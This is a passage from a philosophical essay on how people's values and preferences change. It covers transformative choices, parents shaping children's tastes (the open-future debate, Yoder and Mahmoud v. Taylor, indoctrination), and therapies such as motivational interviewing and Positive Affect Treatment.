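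Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of tasting durian, a pungent fruit, for the first time. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what a person cares about most. Tasting durian seldom does that, but Paul thinks that becoming a vampire or a parent does both, and she calls such experiences transformative.

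1. To choose rationally, a person compares how good each possible outcome would be for her and how likely it is.
2. In many big personal decisions, how good an outcome would be depends on what it would be like to live through it.
3. Nobody can know what a transformative experience is like before having it.
4. So she can't say how good that outcome would be for her.
5. The experience will also change her core preferences, so she doesn't know whose preferences she should use to judge it.
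6. So she can't make the decision rationally by comparing what the two lives would be like.

The conclusion applies only to people who choose on that basis. A woman who has a child because she wants an heir, or refuses Dracula's offer to make her a vampire because she thinks it wrong to drink people's blood, doesn't need to know what being a parent or a vampire feels like. The fourth step also doesn't always hold, because people can judge some experiences without having had them. They know that being burned at the stake would be very bad, for example. Parenthood is a better example for Paul because it suits some people and not others, and she points out that some come to welcome changes they hadn't expected.

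### Asking people who have done it

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew spent more than a decade unsure whether to adopt a child. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that a person in his position can use what other parents say. He doesn't know how much he would value being a parent, but he can treat each possible answer as a separate outcome and estimate its probability. In his simplified example, 10% of parents value parenthood at 10, 60% value it at 3, and 30% value it at −12. The expected value of becoming a parent is then

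0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

If life without a child scores 0, he should not adopt, even though 70% of the parents are glad to have children.

Paul replies that someone who chose this way would be alienated from his own decision and face "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality". Pettigrew answers that he consults other parents because their experience is evidence of how he would feel, and that he still makes the decision himself. That seems right, since a man who learned that nearly everyone like him regretted a choice would be foolish to ignore their regret.

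Pettigrew also discusses another objection, from the philosopher Sarah Moss. He can't rule out that gay men, adoptive parents or people with his circle of friends would give different answers from parents in general. In Moss's view, his estimates therefore aren't knowledge, and only knowledge can give him a reason to act. Pettigrew replies that a doctor whose treatment cured 98% of patients in a trial is in much the same position, because her patient may belong to some group that responds differently. If Moss is right, the difficulty isn't limited to transformative experiences.

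Statistics are less useful against the fifth step of Paul's argument. Even if every vampire reports that he is delighted, the bite itself may have produced his approval. The woman can learn from a survey how satisfied she would be afterwards, but not whether to trust the preferences that would make her satisfied.

Paul proposes that people can choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become, whether or not they enjoy it, or decline it because they would rather not find out. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, objects that this reason is too general. The same wish for discovery would support having a child, emigrating or joining a cult, so it can't help the lonely student decide between the recruiter and a piano teacher.

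### Averaging over past, present and future selves

Pettigrew's answer to the problem of changing preferences is to treat a person as a group, whose members are her past, present and future selves. Each self scores an outcome by its own values, and she takes a weighted average:

value = *w*₁ × past score + *w*₂ × present score + *w*₃ × future score

The weights add up to 1. If she is unsure what will happen, she does this for each possible outcome and then weights each result by how likely she now thinks that outcome is. Pettigrew doesn't average her beliefs over time, because all her selves want accurate beliefs and her present beliefs are her best attempt, whereas her selves may want quite different things from life.

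One of his examples is Aneri, who can train for the police or work as a conservation officer. Police work would frustrate her now because it leaves little room for self-direction. But people often take on values that suit their jobs, and as a police officer she would probably come to value conformity more. The job would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. The scores below are invented, as is the detail that she admired the police as a schoolgirl.

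| Self | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| At school | 6 | 4 |
| Now | 3 | 7 |
| Later, in the job | 8 | 7 |

If Aneri gives these selves weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the police score 5.1 and conservation scores 6.4. If she gives her later self 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the police score 7.3 and conservation scores 6.7.

Someone deciding whether to acquire new values can't simply let her later self decide. Pettigrew describes a woman, Cheragh, who is thinking of writing a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so far that the novel would no longer meet them, and she would regret writing it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had written it.

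The result can also depend on how finely a person describes the outcomes. In another example, Pettigrew considers adopting a girl called Sophie. If he treats being her parent as one outcome, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he separates an introverted Sophie from an extroverted one, adopting scores 0, because his feelings about each will change as he learns more about her. He proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to cover everything that any of his selves will ever care about. But if Paul is right, a man who has never been a parent can't be sure what those things are.

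The main objection concerns the weights a person gives to their different selves. *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) discusses Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. Fernando wants to do this now, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign. His method supports this only if Fernando gives his present self enough weight, but its only strict rule is that the weights add up to 1.

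Pettigrew says that some weights are more reasonable than others. He recommends giving more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, for example because they share more of its values and memories. Burri responds with the example of Fernanda, who wants to spend her money on portraits now but will later prefer to give it to charity. Pettigrew's advice seems to imply that she should commit the money to portraits, even though her later values are arguably better. Burri allows that Fernanda could give extra weight to morally better values, but she would first have to decide which values are better.

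The economists' model of chosen worldviews has the same gap. If the lonely student gives his present self nearly all the weight, he will turn down both the cult and the piano lessons. If he gives most of the weight to his future self, he may accept both. Burri still recommends the book because she doubts that any work in decision theory can do much better.

### Opting and drifting

The Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had already argued in *Big Decisions* (2006) that decision theory has limits of this kind. She compared it to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or outer space. She thought decision theory works for ordinary decisions but not for very small or very big ones.

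Edna Ullmann-Margalit used "opting" for big decisions that transform the person who makes them, such as marrying, emigrating or having a child. According to Callard, Ullmann-Margalit thought that someone who opts has one basis for rational choice before the decision and another after it, and that any judgement about what to choose arbitrarily favours one of them. She doubted that there is a rational way to opt, so she did not conclude that people who opt are irrational, since they could be irrational only if a rational way existed.

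People can change just as much by drifting, taking many small steps without ever facing the big decision. Love often develops this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes two people who smile at each other, then have coffee, then dinner. None of these steps transforms anyone, but decades later they may find that their lives and preferences have changed radically. In *Expanding transformative experience* (2019), Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd argue more generally that many transformative experiences build up gradually.

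The listener with the music feed drifts. She never chooses between her old taste and the one she ends up with, so neither Paul's argument nor Pettigrew's averages apply to anything she does. Couples drift too, and it isn't always bad, but it makes her consent to the change hard to identify, because each time she agreed only to hear the next song.

### The music student

The American philosopher Agnes Callard thinks that the choice between opting and drifting leaves out much of what people do to change their own values. In her book *Aspiration* (2018), she uses the title word for the gradual, purposeful effort to acquire a value one does not yet fully hold. Thomason's review of the book, also titled *Aspiration*, explains how this applies to parenthood. Most people who become parents have already spent time with children, imagined having their own and changed their minds a few times, so the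 decision to go ahead is only one part of a longer change.

Callard's main example is a student who takes a music appreciation class before she can hear what is good about the music. She promises herself chocolate if she sits through the opera, arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she can't back out, and pinches herself to stay awake. Someone who loved music would need none of this. The student thinks she is missing something in the music, and she is trying to hear it. If she only wanted the chocolate, she wouldn't care whether she ever came to enjoy the opera.

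In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard called the kind of reason such a student acts on "proleptic", meaning that it anticipates a value she only partly grasps. Part of the reason already makes sense to her, such as her teacher's approval or the chocolate, but the worth of the music itself will be fully clear to her only if she learns to appreciate it.

Callard distinguishes aspiration from self-cultivation, in which someone changes herself to serve a value she already has. When Callard was a vegetarian, she visited relatives in Hungary who cooked meat for her. She decided that a good guest should enjoy what she is offered, so she set out to like meat. She came to like it without changing her belief in hospitality. When she began a doctorate in classics, by contrast, she could have said only that she wanted "a fulfilling life". She worked through thousands of pages of Greek and Latin to find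 out why they mattered. She later left for philosophy, so aspirants don't always end up where they expect.

### The dilemma of self-creation

It is hard to see how anyone could create a new value in herself. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson, who denied that people can be truly responsible for what they are. If a new value follows from a person's old values, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't, it came to her by chance or from other people, and she did not create it.

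Suppose a man who hates running takes it up because he values his health. If he valued his health more than he hated running, his existing values already determined his choice. If he didn't, he could just as well have given up on his health, and we still don't know why he chose to run. He may have tossed a coin, but then he came to love running by luck. An earlier choice can't explain it either, because that choice would need explaining too, and eventually we reach his infancy, when he chose nothing.

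Callard thinks the dilemma depends on a hidden assumption that the earlier self sets the standard for the later one. In her view, the later self sets the standard, and the student judges her present listening to be a poor version of that of the music lover she hopes to become. The student's present desires still cause her to go to concerts, but whether they are good desires depends on the appreciation they lead to. The new value can then be connected to her earlier self without following from her old values.

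The most convincing part of this answer is that people can partly grasp a value. In Strawson's dilemma, a person is either already committed to a value or cut off from it, but the student is neither. She has heard enough to suspect that there is more to the music, and she didn't infer this from her other values. Acting on her suspicion may even conflict with them, since the concerts take time and money from things she already cares about.

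But something still has to cause the first glimpse of a new value. Callard allows that it may be accidental, as when someone happens to live in Osaka and discovers its remarkable food. She can answer that the years of work that follow are not an accident. That is enough to justify the ordinary credit we give a pianist who practised hard, even if his parents bought the piano. It would not satisfy Strawson, who could say that the pianist's willingness to practise also had a cause.

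The reversal is less convincing. A student may become a devoted listener, or she may decide after ten years that most people at the opera only pretend to enjoy it. These two later selves would judge her early efforts differently, and neither exists yet. We need to know whether the music is worth loving before we can say which one sets the standard.

Callard considers the suggestion that the value of the music, rather than the student's future self, guides the student. She replies that pinching oneself awake is not in itself a response to the value of music, and makes sense as a response only because it is meant to lead to real appreciation. This explains how we can understand what the student is doing, but we could understand a man training himself to love cigarettes just as easily. Callard also argues that the reversal must be possible because people do create themselves. Strawson would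 say that whether people create themselves is what is in dispute.

So her account partly escapes the dilemma. It shows how people can take an active part in acquiring a value they could not have worked out from their old ones, but it doesn't show that their future selves can tell them whether to acquire it.

### The pianist and the recruit

A lonely student who joins a cult can look very much like an aspirant. He senses at his first meeting that the members have something he lacks. He attends rituals before he understands them, pinches himself to stay awake at dawn, and worries about what the older members think of him. A year later he says this was what he had been looking for all along, which is also what Callard expects a successful music student to say.

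Callard answers that nobody can aspire to something worthless. In *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, another chapter of her book, she uses the example of becoming a gangster to argue that aspiration is a kind of learning, and that people can't learn what isn't there. So if the cult's way of life has no value, the recruit only believed that he was aspiring.

This separates him from the pianist, but only for someone who already knows which of the two ways of life has value. The recruit will say that outsiders can't judge because they haven't done the work, and the music student could say the same to a friend who finds opera dull. Callard needs a separate account of the human good here, as Aristotle did to condemn the bandit's son. Her rule also doesn't clearly exclude the cult if it offers something of real value, such as friendship or beautiful singing.

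Callard's description of good teaching is more useful because an outsider can check whether a teacher fits it. She says an aspirant leans on her mentors less and less, like a child learning to ride a bicycle. The recruiter's student becomes more dependent on the recruiter, because each month the student has fewer other people to turn to. Callard's best teacher used to answer her remarks with "Another sentence" and wait until she found one, whereas a recruiter is more likely to supply the sentence.

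Callard also lists the features that let colleges support students who don't yet know what they want to value. Colleges offer many subjects, as well as sport, religion, politics and romance. Professors have authority only in their own fields, and only over students who choose to work in them. Callard herself switched from physics to classics without leaving college, whereas the recruit may lose every friend he has if he loses interest in the ritual.

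These differences are in how other people treat the learner, and his own reasons for trying may be much the same in both places. They are also an imperfect guide, since a strict ballet school may take over its pupils' lives and leave them few friends outside it, yet some of them are certainly aspirants.

At eight, the piano pupil does not fit Callard's account of aspiration, because he has no idea what music might offer him and wants to be outside. She accepts that adults may direct the education of young children who can't yet see its value, though she thinks it would be disrespectful to treat college students the same way. By fifteen he plays for pleasure and may well be working towards music he can't yet fully appreciate. Callard's account can explain what he is doing then, but it can't justify the two years in which he practised only because he had to.

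## Children, education and the right to an open future

An adult who takes up the piano has usually agreed to the lessons. An eight-year-old whose parents sign him up has not, and asking him wouldn't have solved the problem. For his agreement to justify changing what he wants, he would have to understand how the change would affect his life and compare that life with others he might lead, which young children can't do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights*, they have trouble forming stable beliefs, acting on consistent desires and appreciating consequences. The philosopher Tamar Schapiro thinks the problem goes beyond bad choices, because a young child has no settled will of her own from which to choose. Parents can consent on a child's behalf, as they do before an operation, but here the parents' own conduct needs justifying.

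Parents can't avoid the difficulty by leaving a child unshaped, because they have to speak some language to him and feed him something, and he notices what they laugh at. If they never mention religion, he may learn that it doesn't matter much. If they decide not to make him play the piano and he never touches one, their decision has also shaped his tastes. Some neglect of this kind is plainly wrong. In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, the bioethicist Millum points out that most people would criticise parents who left their child to shape her own moral character.

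### Rights held in trust

In his 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future", the American philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a limit on what parents may do. Children share some rights with adults, such as the right not to be assaulted, but only adults can exercise others, such as the right to choose a religion or a job. Feinberg thought that children hold these adult rights in trust. Other people must preserve them until the child grows up, and can violate them "in advance" by closing off the child's future options. For example, cutting off a two-month-old baby's legs would violate her right to walk down the street when she is older, even though she can't walk yet. Feinberg called these rights together the right to an open future, which protects a child's ability to choose among different lives as an adult.

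He was unclear about how open the future must be. He wrote that education should send children into the world "with as many open opportunities as possible", but elsewhere he objected only to closing "key options". Millum reconstructs the argument behind the right roughly as follows.

1. An adult has a right to make certain choices herself, such as which religion to follow.
2. Nobody else may make those choices for her without a very strong justification.
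3. A child will have this right when she grows up.
4. So, without such a justification, nobody may make those choices for her then.
5. So nobody may make them for her now.

Millum rejects the last step, because respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow. A small child hasn't yet made any autonomous decisions that others could respect.

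A man who plants a bomb with a twenty-year timer wrongs the people it kills, even if none was alive when he planted it. Feinberg could say that closing a child's options is similar, but the comparison works only if the grown child has a right to the particular option her parents closed, and adults have few rights of that sort. As Millum says, the right to own property doesn't entitle anyone to a particular piece of it. The example of cutting off a baby's legs doesn't help Feinberg either, since that would violate her right to bodily integrity even if she were never going to walk.

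If parents had to keep every option open, they would also have some odd duties. Millum imagines a sect that admits only people baptised as infants. Its leader offers to baptise Graeme's baby daughter free of charge, and Graeme refuses. He has closed an option that she would have had a right to take up, but hardly anyone would say he wronged her.

An adult has no right that other people leave her preferences alone. A friend may put her off whisky by explaining the evidence linking it to cancer, although he may not hypnotise her without asking. Millum therefore concludes that shaping a child's preferences can't by itself violate a right she will have as an adult. Parents may still wrong a child by how they shape her, for example by brainwashing her until she can't think for herself. So Feinberg's right protects a child's options but not her preferences, and she could reach eighteen with every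 career open to her and a settled wish for only one without that right having been violated.

### The Amish in court

Feinberg wrote his essay in response to *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1972. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, but three fathers from Amish communities, Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, stopped sending their children, aged 14 and 15, after the eighth grade. A county court fined each father $5. The opinions in Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* show that the dispute was partly about who would form the children's tastes. The fathers objected that high school taught competitiveness and worldly success at the age when Amish children prepare for adult baptism. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Amish children "must learn to enjoy physical labor."

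The Court ruled that the First and Fourteenth Amendments prevented Wisconsin from forcing the fathers to send their children to high school. Burger thought that one or two more years of school would add little, because the Amish had supported themselves and obeyed the law for more than 200 years in America. Wisconsin argued that some of the children would leave the community and be badly prepared for life outside it. Burger called this "highly speculative" and found no specific evidence that people were leaving. Justice Byron White agreed with the result but pointed out that many Amish children did leave, according to *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*, an encyclopedia article on the case.

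Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because the Court had weighed the parents' interests against the state's and left out the children's. He thought a child who missed high school might never enter the "new and amazing world of diversity", and that the Court should ask children old enough to have a view. Frieda Yoder had testified that she shared her father's objection to high school, so Douglas accepted the result in her case and dissented in the other two.

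Asking a fourteen-year-old is better than ignoring her, but her answer settles less than Douglas hoped. Frieda may have been sincere and still have believed what her upbringing taught her to believe. The same is true of a girl from a secular family who can't imagine leaving school at fourteen.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court extended the reasoning of *Yoder* from years of schooling to single lessons in *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, a case described in the Congressional Research Service's *Free Exercise of Religion at School* (2025). Montgomery County in Maryland had added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its English lessons. It let parents withdraw their children at first, but stopped within a year. The Court ruled six to three that the county must allow withdrawals while the case continued. It held that a school policy that poses "a very real threat of undermining" the religious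 beliefs parents wish to instil must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the policy is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that mere exposure to ideas doesn't force anyone to give up a religion and warning that parents might now challenge lessons that touch on women's rights or eating meat.

This is close to the reverse of Feinberg's view. He thought the state would ideally let the "largest and most random possible assortment" of influences work on a child, whereas the majority treated an unwelcome influence as a burden on her parents. The ruling doesn't help only religious conservatives, since at least one court has already cited it in finding that a law requiring schools to display the Ten Commandments was coercive. But it protects parents' freedom to pass on their beliefs, which differs from a child's freedom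 to choose her own later.

### Skills of choosing and the ideal of choosing

A school can keep options open for a girl from a devout family by teaching her enough chemistry to become a nurse. It can teach her the skills of autonomy, such as weighing arguments and understanding how people with other beliefs live. It can also promote autonomy as an ideal by telling her that a life she has examined and chosen is better than one she inherited. She could qualify for many careers without learning to question what her parents told her, and she could learn to question it without being told that she should.

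The British philosopher Harry Brighouse defends teaching children the skills of autonomy without promoting autonomy as an ideal, which he calls autonomy-facilitating rather than autonomy-promoting education. He argues that some children are badly suited to the life their parents have in mind for them, and that without these skills they have little chance of finding a better one. In *Democratic Education* (1987), the political theorist Amy Gutmann started instead from citizens' need to deliberate together about how to live, and concluded that neither parents nor the state may use schools to stifle thought about rival ways of life. She later argued that the skills people need to judge political questions are mostly the ones they need to judge their own lives, so a school can hardly teach one set without the other.

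Eamonn Callan, another philosopher of education, also wants children to be able to think for themselves and opposes upbringings that leave them servile towards their parents. But he doubts that a neutral upbringing is the best way to achieve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him and Shelley Burtt for the view that children may best learn traits that autonomy requires, such as steadfastness, by growing up in a particular way of life, including a religious one.

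The American political theorist William Galston thought that a liberal state should protect diversity, not autonomy. He argued that many good citizens live by tradition or obedience, and that a school takes sides against them when it urges every pupil to examine her inherited beliefs. He worried more that children would believe nothing deeply than that they would believe something too deeply. Yet he also insisted that people must be able to leave their communities, which he thought requires them to know about the alternatives and be able to assess them. Schools would then have to teach most of what Brighouse wants them to teach. The two disagree mainly about whether teachers should also praise the examined life. Teachers may find it hard to teach these skills without seeming to praise it, since a pupil who spends years comparing worldviews in class may well conclude that this is what intelligent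 people do.

Ebels-Duggan, in *How Not to Solve the Liberal Dilemma of Childrearing*, denies that an open future is a neutral alternative to teaching values. In her sense, an option is open to people if they can take it seriously for their own lives. Good parents deliberately close some options, for example by raising a child who can't seriously consider living as a complete egoist. Parents must rely on their own view of what is worthwhile to decide which options to keep open. Amish parents do this too, and in their view they deny their children nothing of value. Critics must therefore argue that the Amish are wrong to think their way of life uniquely valuable, and can't object merely that they teach a particular outlook.

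She is right that nobody can choose a range of options without judging what is worth having. Her argument is weaker against teaching general skills of judgement, which would help someone defend the Amish life as well as leave it. The Amish baptise people only in late adolescence, because they want each person to take on the obligations voluntarily. Even Amish parents therefore have some reason to let their daughter find out what she would be giving up.

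### Ten years of violin

In 2003 the American philosopher Claudia Mills objected that nobody can give a child an open future, because every serious pursuit closes off others. Suppose that parents make a girl practise the violin for two hours a day from the age of six to sixteen. She spends about 7,300 hours that she can't also spend on gymnastics, Mandarin or resting. At sixteen she is good enough to audition for a conservatoire but far too old to start training as an Olympic gymnast. If her parents had let her stop at seven, they would probably have closed off the conservatoire instead. If they had given her one term of everything, she might have done nothing well and come to believe that nothing deserves ten years of work.

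Her parents can't settle the matter by counting options, because it isn't clear what to count. A career as a violinist might count as one option or as many, one for each orchestra. The usual reply to Mills is that a child needs only a reasonable range of valuable options and the ability to choose among them. The philosopher Mianna Lotz takes roughly this view. On her account, the parents have done nothing wrong as long as their daughter also gets a decent general education and learns to think for herself.

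This is sensible, but it gives up what made Feinberg's argument attractive. He seemed to derive what parents owe children from the rights of adults, and those rights don't determine which range is reasonable. Millum (2025), in *No right to an open future*, argues that there is no distinctive right of this kind, and that whatever is sound in the claims made for it rests on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. The violin case supports his view. If the ten years were wrong, it was because the girl was miserable, had no time for friends or couldn't refuse even at fifteen, and we can object to any of those things without the idea of an open future.

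A better defence of the parents is that some skills are very hard to acquire after childhood, so a girl who is allowed to choose freely at six may have fewer choices at twenty. The philosopher Anthony O'Hear argued that too much choice during education can restrict choice later. Fitz-Claridge (1995), in *All choices restrict future choices*, answered that every choice does this, and that what matters is whether the child learns through her own free choice. Fitz-Claridge is right that the need to start early doesn't justify forcing a child to play, unless playing is worth what she loses by it. But if parents never compelled a child to do anything, her passing moods at six would settle some choices permanently.

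Feinberg suggested that parents follow a child's natural bent from as early as possible, so that she contributes as much as she can to the adult she becomes. A girl who kept picking up a violin would then be encouraged to play it. Feinberg's advice is poor in general because, as Millum observes, a shy child benefits from practising social skills and a lazy one from exercise.

The parents' motives also matter. In *Music Lessons*, Gordon describes musicians' anger when the journalist Mark Oppenheimer told parents to stop forcing children to learn instruments. Gordon was angry too, but thought Oppenheimer asked good questions, such as why these children learn the violin and not the guitar, which they could soon play at a campfire. If parents choose the violin because it impresses other parents, they are using their daughter's childhood for their own purposes, even if she grows up to love Brahms.

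### Four definitions of indoctrination

People who object to an upbringing often call it indoctrination. Philosophers of education have defined indoctrination by the teacher's method, the content taught, the teacher's intention or the result. Whether teaching arithmetic, a religion or a love of reading counts as indoctrination depends on which definition is used.

| A teacher indoctrinates if | Arithmetic | A religion | A love of reading |
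|---|---|---|---|
| she uses methods that bypass reasoning | Yes, when pupils chant their tables | Only if she relies on drill or authority | Yes, since a bedtime story gives no argument for reading |
| she teaches disputed doctrines as true | No | Yes, even if she welcomes objections | No |
| she wants pupils to believe regardless of the evidence | Rarely, since pupils can check sums with beans | Depends on the teacher | Only if she wants them to love books whatever reading does to their lives |
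| her pupils can no longer take objections seriously | Not if they can recognise a mistake | Depends on the pupil | Only if they can't see how anyone could live well without books |

The definition by method is too broad, because small children can't follow most arguments and must learn some things without them, as Peters recognized when he wrote about habit. Antony Flew preferred to define indoctrination by its content, as the teaching of doctrines that are false or not known to be true. But a biology teacher who punishes every question about evolution seems to indoctrinate her pupils, even though what she teaches is true. Nor does a priest seem to indoctrinate his class if he discusses the best arguments against God with them.

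Ivan Snook defines indoctrination as teaching with the intention that pupils believe something regardless of the evidence. This works well for the priest and the biology teacher, but it wrongly excludes some sincere people. A mother who thinks all the evidence supports her faith may still treat every doubt as a sin. Her son then learns to ignore evidence, even though she doesn't intend him to.

Callan and Dylan Arena focus on the closed mind that such teaching produces. Their account best explains what the son has lost, but it explains less well whom to blame, since a timid child may become closed-minded even under a teacher who did everything she could to prevent it. An accusation is therefore fair only if the child's mind is closed and the teacher did something, knowingly or carelessly, to close it.

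Philosophers developed these definitions for beliefs, and they fit tastes only loosely, because nobody can refute a fondness for novels. But a person can ask whether reading is worth the time she gives it, and an upbringing that left her unable to ask this would have much the same fault.

### When the upbringing forms the judge

A boy whose parents make him keep up the piano at eight may be glad of it at fifteen. If they had let him quit and bought him a football instead, he might be just as glad of that. The philosopher John Rawls held that we should choose for others as they would choose for themselves if they were rational and old enough to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this principle gives parents no single answer, because each adult the child might become could approve of the choices that produced him.

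Clayton (2013), in *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing*, focuses instead on the possibility that a child will later reject her upbringing. If a woman rejects the religion her parents raised her in, they have made her serve an end she disowns. Parents can't predict whether this will happen, because people who think freely disagree about religion. They can also raise a child well without enrolling her in a faith. Clayton concludes that they have a strong reason not to baptise her, teach her to pray or encourage her to believe, even if they also teach her to decide for herself later. He applies the same rule to atheists who train a child to reject religion, and to parents who press a controversial view about which goals are worth pursuing. Morality is an exception, because nobody's claim to independence entitles her to treat others unjustly.

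This would condemn most conscientious parents. David Archard distinguishes parents who set out to enrol a child in a doctrine from those whose child comes to share it because she shares their life. Children may also grow up to regret what their parents left out of their upbringing. Graeme's daughter might wish at thirty that he had let the sect baptise her. Clayton could answer that, although she has lost an option, nobody made her serve a cause she rejects. That is a real difference, though it may not console her.

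A thorough enough upbringing poses a worse problem for Clayton's view. If a cult could guarantee that every child born into it would approve of her upbringing for life, its members would not have to fear that she would later reject it. Clayton has to reply that independence also requires being able to deliberate about other goals and pursue them. A grown child's approval then counts only if she could have withheld it, and for that she must have met people who live differently and learned to judge what they tell her.

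Parents who cultivate a taste in a child owe the child a justification that doesn't depend on the child's later approval. The parents of a boy who took piano lessons at eight might say that music gives lasting pleasure to many people who learn it young, that he could not have judged this at that age, and that the lessons left him time to play outside. Those reasons would still be good if he had grown up to hate the piano. If they bribed him with sweets or hoped to impress the neighbours, they should tell him so when he asks.

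What he says should also count for more as he grows. In the Gillick case, about contraceptive advice for girls under 16, the British judge Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide gives way once the child understands enough to make up his own mind. If the pupil asks to stop at fifteen, he knows what playing is like and what else he could do with his evenings. His parents can try to persuade him, but they can't overrule him on the ground that he will thank them at thirty, because their decision would have helped to produce that gratitude.

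## Therapy that changes what patients want

Most adults who see a therapist have asked for help to change, whereas an eight-year-old has little say in who shapes him. A man who drinks every evening may see a therapist because he wants to stop wanting whisky. This second-order desire conflicts with his desire for a drink, and if the therapy succeeds, he loses a desire he did not want.

People sometimes manage this without a therapist. *Volitional personality trait change* describes two 16-week experiments in which people who wanted to raise a trait, such as extraversion, tended to report that it had increased. The researchers also tested two ways of helping them. Teaching people to plan exactly when and how they would act helped, but the other method had no effect.

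A therapist can't always support a patient's second-order desire, though. A woman with anorexia may wish she never felt hungry, and no decent therapist would help her with that.

### Drawing out reasons to change

Motivational interviewing is a way of talking with people who are ambivalent about changing. The psychologist William Miller first described it in 1983 and developed it with Stephen Rollnick. If a counsellor lectures a drinker about his liver, he will probably defend his drinking. In motivational interviewing, she instead asks what he would like to be different and repeats the gist of his answers. She listens for "change talk", which is anything he says in favour of changing, such as that he hates being hungover when his daughter wants to play. She asks him to say more about that, and spends less time on "sustain talk", his reasons for continuing to drink. She also points out where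 his drinking conflicts with his wider goals. If he decides to cut down, they make a plan together.

In *What's wrong with motivational interviewing?*, Forsberg, Forsberg and Miller count more than 2,000 controlled trials, many of which found benefits. They also cite evidence that counsellors influence how much change talk clients produce, and that the balance between change talk and sustain talk predicts what clients later do. But counsellors have practised the method so differently that it is often unclear what a trial tested. In one trial, Miller wrote the manual and trained and supervised the therapists himself, and the treatment did not affect clients' outcomes.

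### Is the counsellor steering?

If counsellors can influence what clients say, and so perhaps what clients do, they may be manipulating those clients. *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care* sets out this objection, drawing on work by Isra Black and Lisa Forsberg. A counsellor who encourages only some of a client's remarks may change the client's behaviour even if those remarks don't express his deeper values. The client may then decide without properly weighing good reasons not to change.

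One reply is that even skilled counsellors often fail, as we would expect if they can work only with motives the client already has. This is weak evidence, as the article recognises, because the method could manipulate some people and have no effect on others, just as advertising can manipulate some people even though most advertisements fail.

Defenders also point out that the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons and doesn't impose hers. But a drinker has reasons both to drink and to stop, and the counsellor chooses which ones to ask about. Miller and Rollnick seem to think the method can do more than reveal what people want. *Ethical Challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care* (Black and Forsberg, 2020) reports that Miller and Rollnick have consistently said it would be wrong to use the method in sales. There would be little reason to object to that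 use if the method could only help customers discover what they really wanted.

A counsellor can avoid steering the drinker covertly by telling him at the start that she will ask mostly about his reasons for cutting down, and explaining why. *From Persuasion to Partnership*, an article on vets who use the method with pet owners, includes informed consent among the practitioner's responsibilities. The conversation would still be unbalanced, so she could also ask him for his best reasons to keep drinking before they agree on a goal. This might reduce his change talk, but pushing for more may not work anyway. According to *Self-determination theory in health care and its relations to motivational interviewing*, such pressure is likely to reduce patients' autonomy and make the conversation less effective.

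Openness helps less when the client sees no problem. In *Motivational Interviewing*, a 1994 article on the ethics of his method, Miller observed that therapists typically speak of a motivation problem when they see a need for change and the client doesn't. The counsellor then can't claim to be serving the client's second-order desire, because the client may not have one.

### Training people to enjoy things again

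Many depressed people lose interest and pleasure in what they used to enjoy, which is called anhedonia. In behavioural activation, a therapist helps the patient plan activities that might be rewarding. The patient does them whether or not she feels like it, because waiting for the desire to return would keep her from the experiences that might revive it. Aristotle's learners also had to act before they enjoyed it. But Craske, Meuret and colleagues (2023), in *Positive affect treatment targets reward sensitivity*, note that behavioural activation had only limited effects on positive feelings in the few studies that reported them. They suspect that therapists have paid too little attention to how patients experience the activities.

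Positive Affect Treatment takes 15 weekly sessions. Patients first plan pleasant activities and relive each one in detail afterwards. Later they practise noticing good things, taking credit for their part in them and imagining future ones, and then do exercises in gratitude and generosity. Its developers compared it with a therapy aimed only at negative feelings, in which patients face situations they avoid, question their fears and practise breathing.

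Researchers have run three randomised trials of the new treatment. The first, *Positive Affect Treatment for Depression and Anxiety*, enrolled 96 patients, and those who received the new treatment gained more positive feeling by the six-month follow-up (0.52 standard deviations). The second enrolled 85 adults with very little positive feeling. Those who received the new treatment did better by 0.64 on a combined measure of clinical state and by 0.47 on positive feeling. They also reported more desire and motivation. But interviewers who didn't know which treatment people had received found no difference in anhedonia, and in a laboratory task the patients given the new treatment were no more willing than the others to work hard for a reward.

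The third trial, published in 2026, was less encouraging. Its abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Why Feeling Good is Harder than Not Feeling Bad*, reports an advantage of only 0.27 on the combined measure among 98 adults, and 0.21 a month after treatment. ReachMD's *Positive Affect Treatment Improves Clinical Status in Low Positive Affect* (2026) adds that the advantage came mainly from depression and anxiety symptoms. The two groups did not differ significantly in anhedonia or positive feeling, and their scores for wanting and enjoying rewards rose by similar amounts.

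The treatment probably helps people somewhat more than the competing therapy, but the evidence that it is better at reviving desire has weakened. Every patient in the two later trials received one therapy or the other, so the trials can't show how much of the improvement seen in both groups would have happened without treatment.

### Changes that nobody mentioned

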